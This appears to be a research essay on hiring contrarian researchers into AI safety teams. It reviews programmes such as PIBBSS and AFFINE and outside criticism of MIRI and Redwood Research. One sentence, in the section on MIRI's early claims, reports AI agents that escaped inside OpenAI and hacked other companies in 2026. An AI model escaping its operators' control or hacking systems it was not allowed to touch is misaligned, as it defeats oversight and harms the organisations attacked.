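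Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, counts this work as a success but notes that the ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS got involved. Ammann was replying to *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), in which Kidd explained giving the organisation $25,000 and urged it to remain a home for "weird ideas", fearing that it was drifting towards mainstream research. Ammann admitted to not being entirely happy with PIBBSS's concrete research outputs after its first two years, and thought that intriguing theories had often led nowhere because nothing forced researchers to derive testable predictions from them. PIBBSS had therefore begun to favour theoretical work that could quickly be tested against evidence.

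One commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work as depending on immediate feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Lucas Teixeira, its research director, said it would. He also said that mentors make the final choice of summer fellows. That probably helps fellows get useful advice, but a candidate who mainly argues that the mentors are mistaken has to find one who welcomes the criticism.

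Ammann's experience suggests that the five-person team should set a date for the first test of a contrarian's agenda. The agenda doesn't have to succeed quickly, because a theory that is many years from a useful safety method can still yield a prediction about today's models that someone can test by the spring.

### Thirty people in a chateau

The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar in the Czech countryside, thought that pressure to produce visible results had pushed newcomers into easy problems and away from the foundations of alignment. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), they asked for $179,520 and said the project would very likely end without any clearly promising research. They hoped participants would come to understand the problem well enough to work on it later or explain it to governments.

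People asking for money rarely predict their own failure, and this prediction let funders judge the risk properly. It also made the seminar hard to evaluate, since the seminar would mainly produce understanding.

Thirty people attended AFFINE from late April to late May 2026. They had mentors but mostly taught one another, using an app to show which topics they could explain. At first, many tried to produce something impressive. An attendee recalled in a comment on *AFFINE a retrospective* that the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through and told everyone to stop trying to do this.

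A month after the seminar, participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. On average, they were still in touch with about seven people they had met there. But people can enjoy a month in a chateau, make friends and feel that they understand alignment much better without being any closer to solving it. The organisers wrote that the numbers don't matter, and admitted that they had "messed up a bunch", including by scheduling too many activities.

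Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher, had raised a more basic objection before the seminar. Mayer's students tended to avoid the hard parts of alignment by turning to something with a clearer path, such as linear algebra, and Mayer thought the organisers had no account of the skills that would prevent this. Mateusz Bagiński, one of the organisers, replied that they knew about the danger and would try to teach those skills, although he didn't expect most people to acquire them. Mayer later joined the seminar as a mentor. Nobody has published a test of whether the participants improved.

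AFFINE wanted to select technically skilled people who were "decent team players" and would not disrupt the group. That is reasonable for thirty people living in one building, provided the organisers don't count persistent disagreement as disruption.

AFFINE's view that most AI safety work avoids the central problem is a minority view in the field. At the chateau, though, a participant who concluded that ordinary experiments on current models were the best approach would have been the lone dissenter.

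### What a fair trial would need

None of these programmes set out to compare contrarians with conventional recruits, so we can't tell from their reports which are better. Successes are also hard to attribute to any one programme. About a fifth of 647 alumni of nine fellowships related to AI safety had done more than one fellowship, so several programmes could claim credit for the same person's career. Bagiński, for example, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024 before helping to organise AFFINE.

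A fair trial would first have to establish who is a contrarian. Organisers could ask applicants to assign probabilities to ten claims that most alignment researchers accept, ask a large sample of researchers to do the same, and measure how far each applicant's answers differ from theirs. This would separate unusual opinions from unusual backgrounds, which neither Refine nor PIBBSS did, and stop organisers from deciding afterwards that the successful recruits were the contrarian ones.

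The two groups would also need to be equally able. A new alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, offers a good model for measuring ability. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how the team paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal. Applicants had to identify a gap in current research and explain how they would fill it and share the results. The team graded the proposals without knowing who had written them. Draganov thought that nearly everything the team learned about research ability came from these tests and the references, and that interviews mainly helped to judge fit.

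Even when grading is anonymous, graders who share the field's assumptions may mark down a proposal that rejects those assumptions, so the panel should include people who disagree with one another about alignment. They could give separate marks for the quality of the reasoning and for whether they expect the idea to work.

Chance should then decide who gets the job. When a team has two finalists with similar marks, one contrarian and one conventional, as the five-person team does, it could toss a coin. Over many such hires, this would spread hidden differences, such as a friendly manager or an easy project, roughly evenly between the two groups.

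The main difficulty in comparing contrarian and conventional recruits is the number of hires required. Suppose that 10% of contrarian recruits and 2% of conventional ones eventually produce a major new agenda. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 140 people in each group. The three PIBBSS cohorts had only 50 fellows between them. If 20 organisations each filled one post a year, tossing a coin to choose between a contrarian and a conventional candidate, they would need 14 years to hire enough people.

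Programmes could get an answer sooner by grading recruits' work. About 64 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between contrarians' work and other recruits' work. The assessors should not work for the programme or know which group each recruit belongs to. Besides new ideas, they should measure other things that matter to a safety team, including how many planted faults each recruit's team finds, how accurate its forecasts are and how many colleagues leave.

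The follow-up should last at least five years, because highly novel papers tend to overtake ordinary ones only from their fourth year, and Refine's score already looked different after one year. It should include everyone who started, especially those who gave up or left the field, because a proud organiser is most likely to lose touch with them.

Most existing programmes have more good applicants than places, so they could start small by drawing lots for the last few places and keeping in touch with the people who missed out. With such a lottery, Shimi could have compared his five participants with five similar people who spent those three months doing something else.

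## Insularity and outside criticism in alignment groups

Most of these programmes judged their own results. Two alignment groups have also faced long, detailed criticism from outsiders, who complained in both cases that the group drew mainly on people who already agreed with it. Enough years have passed to see which complaints were correct.

The older group, the Singularity Institute, was founded in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For years it mostly wrote about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people and tried to get others to take those dangers seriously. Its members were contrarians among computer scientists, few of whom worried about such machines, but they largely agreed with one another. They expected a very powerful AI to pursue goals, thought those goals would be disastrous for people unless somebody designed them with great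 care, and believed that designing them would take a new mathematical theory.

### Karnofsky's criticism

People kept asking GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, answered in 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which recommended against donating.

In the part of the essay about AI, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had designed a safe AI, written a formal argument for its safety, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the AI on, because nobody could have tested the theory first, and complicated plans usually fail without feedback.

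Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that carries out its own plans. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it works out several routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. Almost all software worked this way, so he expected very capable AI to do the same, and he found no clear argument from the institute that it wouldn't.

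Karnofsky's other criticisms were of the institute as an organisation. Few respected outsiders had endorsed its specific claims. It had passed up chances to test itself, for example by producing a useful invention that people with no interest in its theories would pay for. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to justify this. He also considered the 2009 theft of $118,803 from the institute, about 22% of that year's budget, a serious failure of hiring or financial controls.

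The belief in superior rationality matters most here because it can make a group insular without anyone intending it. If members think outsiders reject their arguments because outsiders reason badly, a rejection gives them no reason to check the argument. They will also prefer to hire people who accept their arguments, since agreement looks like good judgement. Karnofsky thought this was already happening, and that the institute was too selective about whom it hired and whose feedback it took seriously.

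His complaint about testing is much stronger than his complaint about endorsements. A group with plenty of endorsements from its field would not be contrarian. Barry Marshall had no endorsements in 1983, but he did have patients, bacteria and eventually a randomised trial.

### How the institute replied

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism and agreed with a lot of it. He said the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour.

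In the public discussion that followed, Muehlhauser described phoning the institute's official advisers after he took over. Most were pleased to hear from him and said that nobody there had asked for their advice before. He had since solved most management problems by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had dealt with the same problem, and doing what they said. One reader suggested that if the institute had neglected the basic books on running a non-profit, it might also have neglected the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Poor bookkeeping is weak evidence about anyone's theory of AI, but a habit of not asking outsiders could plausibly cause both kinds of mistake.

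In his longer response, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, but said that writing up hundreds of them properly takes a lot of time and money. He agreed that designing a safe AI would be extremely hard, but thought that not trying would be worse. He wrote that the institute should probably close and pass on its donors and best staff if somebody started a more effective organisation that was just as flexible. He thought reform would be easier, though, because the institute had already gathered money, attention and people.

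Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the institute, answered the argument about tools separately. He argued that calling a system a tool would not make it much easier to design safely, because it would still need people who could read a mathematical specification and foresee what the machine would do.

### Looking for the missing counterarguments

Karnofsky later changed his mind about the risk and explained why in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). In 2012 he had assumed that the relevant experts knew of strong arguments against the institute and weren't bothering to make them. After he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning, he got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily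 have a concrete reason to dismiss it.

In 2014, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out arguments much like the institute's, but more clearly. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools. After a conference in early 2015, he stopped believing that there were strong counterarguments he had not yet seen.

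He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise. Someone can be excellent at improving today's AI systems without having thought hard about what a far more capable one would do.

When no established researchers support a candidate's view, a hiring committee can't tell from that alone whether they have a good answer to it or have never considered it. Karnofsky faced the same problem and found out by talking to the researchers. A committee could ask three or four specialists for their best objection to the view, and treat the lack of support as much weaker evidence against it if none of them can produce one.

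Karnofsky had also grown closer to the people he was judging. One of his housemates, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Karnofsky acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part, though he thought a relatively minor one. Anyone in his position would find it hard to tell how minor. But other people can check whether AI researchers had published good counterarguments by 2015, a part of his reasoning that doesn't depend on who his friends were.

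### A review whose result MIRI predicted

Someone can accept that a problem is real without accepting a particular way of solving it. By 2016, Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder that had to decide whether MIRI's research was useful.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight academics helped review the papers. Daniel Dewey, who managed the funder's AI grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

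The reviewers mostly found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In total, it seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. One paper was an exception, since its reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's chosen problems was crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind modern AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning seems to be heading that way.

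MIRI had predicted this verdict before the review. It said that, whether or not the research had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

If MIRI was right, the review provided almost no evidence about the quality of the research. Suppose the research had a 50% chance of being good before the review, and that reviewers with limited time are unimpressed by 95% of bad research. If they are also unimpressed by 80% of good research of this unfamiliar kind, their verdict lowers the chance only to 46%. If they are unimpressed by just 30% of such good research, the verdict lowers it to 24%.

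A group with truly new ideas could reasonably make MIRI's prediction, but a group that had stopped learning from outsiders would make it too. The one admired paper shows that the reviewers could recognise good technical work, although it was about computer-checked proofs, which already had an established research community. The prediction would have been more useful if MIRI had said how much discussion it expected would convince a sceptical reviewer, because then it could have turned out to be wrong.

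### Why the funder paid anyway

The funder had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year but gave $500,000 instead. According to MIRI (2016), this was still its largest grant so far. The funder thought its assessment might be mistaken. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about the work, and the funder suggested that he might understand it better than the others. He was also closer to MIRI than they were, and the funder had asked for newer papers partly to avoid any he might have collaborated on.

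Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI for being unusual. MIRI was more pessimistic about standard methods than most AI safety researchers, so it seemed well placed to look for ways those methods could go wrong. The funder was paying for a wider range of ideas across the field, which MIRI could provide even if everyone at MIRI agreed.

The same arrangement would be much less suitable for a team that advises on releases. If everyone on that team shares a mistaken assumption, the existence of a sceptical institute elsewhere will not stop the release.

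The funder also believed that MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, and that this had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. Contrarians can therefore make it harder for others to agree with them, even when they are right.

Open Philanthropy still increased its support for MIRI, recommending $3.75 million over three years in 2017. By then, a machine learning researcher it respected had reviewed MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements very positively. In 2019, Open Philanthropy added about $2.65 million over two years, although its view of the basic arguments for and against the support had changed little.

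### Research that outsiders could not read

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, because it worried that publishing them might help companies build more capable AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, criticized this kind of secrecy when McLean interviewed her. She thought it suggests that the results are not very good, because the researchers have had little feedback from people with other perspectives, and because a group with impressive results would be more tempted to share them. The point about feedback seems right, but the one about temptation is weaker, since a careful group would try hardest not to share a result that was both impressive and dangerous, and the unilateralist's curse is a good reason to hold it back.

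A group can get criticism of a result without making it public. During the 2016 review, MIRI asked the funder to keep one unpublished result confidential and presented it in person to Christiano and Dewey, who wrote reviews. Review by two people is much better than no review, although a whole field would provide far more reviewers.

At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. In early 2024, it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it prioritized policy and public communication instead.

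Few research groups admit failure so plainly, and MIRI deserves credit for this error correction. But most of the work stayed private, so other researchers could not see which ideas had failed or why, and could learn very little from it. Others need to be able to read about a failure for it to become one of Refine's "productive mistakes". Nobody can say whether an outside specialist would have found the difficulty in 2018.

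In an interview with McLean, Evan Hubinger partly defended MIRI's earlier theoretical work. He argued that theory was the best option available when MIRI did much of that work, because no highly capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. A research agenda that was sensible when a group adopted it can be a poor choice five years later, and an insular group may be slow to notice.

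### Which early claims gained support

MIRI's most important early claim was that somebody would have to work out how to make powerful AI pursue the goals people intend, and that this would be hard. MIRI was writing about the problem in depth by 2001, when very few others were. Every leading AI company now employs people to work on it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) describe AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies in the summer of 2026, an incident that makes the concern much harder to dismiss as science fiction.

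MIRI has also mostly won the disagreement about tools and agents. By 2016, Karnofsky had conceded that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool, and that people might find it extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. Programmers now routinely hand AI agents tasks that take hours.

Other early ideas have held up less well. Jamie Bernardi told McLean that people once imagined an AI would reach general intelligence by reasoning from first principles, whereas today's systems get most of their ability from enormous amounts of human data. MIRI's mathematical agenda never convinced the funder's advisers.

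The strongest claim, made by Yudkowsky and Soares in a 2025 book, is that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. This is still in dispute. Yoshua Bengio praised the book and a congressman held up a copy in Congress, but neither shows how many experts agree with it. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is alarming, but far from near certainty.

This is roughly what one would expect, because MIRI's contrarian claim that the field was ignoring a serious problem was much more likely to be true than its claim that a particular theory would solve it. Anyone who had accepted or rejected MIRI's views as a package would have been wrong about one of these claims.

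### Redwood Research and its critics

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, started doing alignment research in 2021. It was less of an outsider than MIRI had been, because a rich funder and a growing community already shared its concerns.

For its first project, Redwood tried to train a filter so reliable that a language model would never continue a story with someone getting injured. The stories were a test case, and if the filter had worked, researchers could have tried the same method on dangerous behaviour. The method fell well short, and the team still found failures just by sampling stories at random.

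In 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They wrote that it had received about $21 million, two-thirds of it for its own work, and had hired almost entirely from the effective altruism community. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, experience they compared to that of a new PhD graduate. They were not surprised that Redwood's first project failed, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make AI systems reliable against deliberate attempts to fool them. The critics thought Redwood could have saved a lot of time by reading more and talking to a few of those researchers.

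The critics also questioned whether anyone was well placed to tell Redwood this. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, and one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Many of the funder's staff also worked in an office that Redwood ran. About ten people told the critics that they felt pressure to conform or defer to others there. The critics admitted that these complaints were vague, and outsiders cannot check them because they were anonymous.

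Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that the critics' method would make any ambitious research programme look bad, because after a failure it is always easy to explain why it was bound to happen. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected the projects to fail. He thought Redwood had chosen an interesting problem but executed the work badly. The team had tried to do two ambitious things at once, then spent several months on follow-up work that it should have been able to judge in one or two.

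The critics accepted part of this. They said they had not meant to attack the choice of problem, and some raised their opinion of Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, whom Steinhardt rated above most people with PhDs in machine learning.

But Steinhardt's reply also supports the critics' point about inexperience. He recalled that the team had been stuck for a few weeks on a problem equivalent to one specialists already knew about. An outsider who thought the whole project hopeless could still have recognised that problem in an afternoon.

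The critics' comparison of results was less fair. They judged Redwood's best paper to be no more impressive than two papers produced with far less money, one mainly by two independent researchers and another by two PhD students. They acknowledged picking those papers from among the best by academic and independent researchers, so the comparison leaves out the low-budget projects that failed.

### What Redwood says now

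In January 2026, Redwood published *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a long conversation about its history between Shlegeris, who was there from the start, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined in December 2021. They are in some ways harsher on Redwood than the critics had been.

Shlegeris said the first project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and had little influence on later work. He wished the team had assumed its first paper would be poor and started with a month-long project. The first version of the paper also made the results sound better than they were. Several people objected, most helpfully Karnofsky, and Redwood published a correction and an apology.

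The exaggeration had a lot to do with recruiting. Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff and wanted to become the obvious place for safety researchers to work, so Shlegeris felt pressure to project strength. He now thinks Redwood should have relied on very high standards of accuracy and honesty, and that these would have attracted the people it most wanted. This is plausible, but Redwood never tested it.

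Redwood then put much of its effort into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The idea came from a small circle. Researchers at Anthropic had shared unpublished work, and Christiano thought interpretability was a reasonable direction. Shlegeris also thought it would suit his talent for inventing mathematical concepts, which he now considers a bad reason to choose a research agenda.

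The team developed a way to score how well an explanation accounted for a model's behaviour. Explanations that researchers had already proposed scored much worse than expected. During a week's holiday in late 2022, Shlegeris wondered whether the work made sense. Redwood gradually changed direction, and he now thinks it should not have done interpretability at all.

This is evidence that a close-knit group can correct itself. Redwood learned that the explanations were poor without being told by outsiders, because it had built a test that could reveal this and accepted the result. The correction still took about a year, which Greenblatt blames on the team's weak sense of how to set priorities and when to give up. Researchers usually learn such things from more experienced colleagues, whom the critics had said Redwood lacked.

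Greenblatt also worries that Redwood may have overcorrected. A group can easily become too cautious after a bold project goes badly, and Redwood now favours work that is fairly sure to be useful. He thinks the field as a whole puts too little effort into ambitious and very different ideas.

### Insularity across the field

McLean's interviews suggest that these problems extended beyond two organisations. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean asked 17 AI safety experts what big mistakes their movement had made. Eight said it was too insular, and four said its members did not think enough for themselves.

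The eight had different concerns. Some wanted better relations with researchers who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination, and others wanted more contact with universities, where strangers review each other's papers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thought that computer scientists often misunderstood human values because they did not consult social scientists, who would tell them that norms come from people's interactions and are not a fixed list. Others complained about jargon that puts newcomers off. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that some of the insularity was deliberate, because people preferred working with those who already agreed with them.

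Alex Turner complained of "hero worship" towards a few leading thinkers, and Ole Jorgensen thought that many people defer to others without realising it. If so, this would be a serious problem for a hiring committee, because a candidate who has absorbed a famous researcher's opinions can sincerely describe them as their own. It might help to ask the candidate which of that researcher's views they reject, and why.

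The numbers are only a rough guide. Even if the 17 respondents had been a random sample, eight of them mentioning insularity would be compatible with anything from about 23% to 72% of the field seeing it as a problem. McLean did not choose them at random. McLean also asked an open question, so the nine who did not mention insularity may well have agreed that it was a problem. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, although several respondents criticised it. The respondents who volunteered that their own movement is insular were at least aware of the possibility.

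More recent evidence is mixed. Outside evaluators gained much closer access to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, but the employers MATS interviewed a year earlier still hired mainly through people they knew, which tends to keep outsiders out.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt also thought that people who care a great deal about safety can feel pressure to keep quiet. In their view, some Anthropic employees held back doubts about the company's safety research to avoid undercutting their colleagues. Staff who expect their employer to behave recklessly can talk frankly about makeshift precautions, but those who joined because they believed the company would be careful have more reason to sound optimistic, and may come to believe what they say. Shlegeris and Greenblatt were judging from outside Anthropic, at an organisation that used to compete with it for recruits. Putting McLean's questions to a larger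 random sample, including people at MIRI, could show whether the field has become more open.

### What a close circle is good for

Shared assumptions save time and can improve criticism. A researcher who had to argue at every meeting that advanced AI could be dangerous would have little time left to discuss her results. By 2016, Karnofsky had come to think that people who share an organisation's basic premises are unusually useful critics, though he still wanted to hear from people who rejected those premises. Critics who accept the premises can go straight to the weak step in a plan.

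A close-knit group can also protect an idea that is still too unfamiliar for outsiders to judge. If MIRI had needed approval from mainstream AI researchers in 2001, it would probably have given up on alignment, and the field might have started years later. Steinhardt similarly said that an ordinary machine learning researcher would have called the problem in Redwood's first project infeasible, but that he himself would not have treated this as a reason to avoid it.

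The drawback of insularity is that researchers share blind spots, which may be why biological claims from centralised communities replicated less often than those from decentralised ones. There is no apparent reason to expect alignment research to avoid this problem.

Much of this conflict goes away if a group asks outsiders the questions they can answer. In both cases, outsiders were unreliable judges of whether an unfamiliar problem was worth working on, but they were much better at judging whether work was technically strong or whether somebody had already tried a method and got stuck. Open Philanthropy's review similarly used the academics mainly to judge progress on MIRI's chosen topics, and relied on its own advisers to judge whether those topics mattered.

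Asking outside specialists for a review takes little time compared with what it can save. If four people lose three weeks to a difficulty that specialists already understand, the project loses 60 working days. A review that takes one person three days is worth having if it has more than a one in 20 chance of preventing that loss.

Before anyone starts on a new agenda, the five-person safety team could send a short plan to an outside specialist, whether the plan is the contrarian's or comes from the other four. The team should ask what others have tried and where they failed, and need not be discouraged if the specialist also calls the whole idea silly. Before the answer arrives, each member should write down what the specialist could say that would change the plan. A member who cannot think of anything is in the position MIRI was in before its review, and an outside opinion is unlikely to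 help them.
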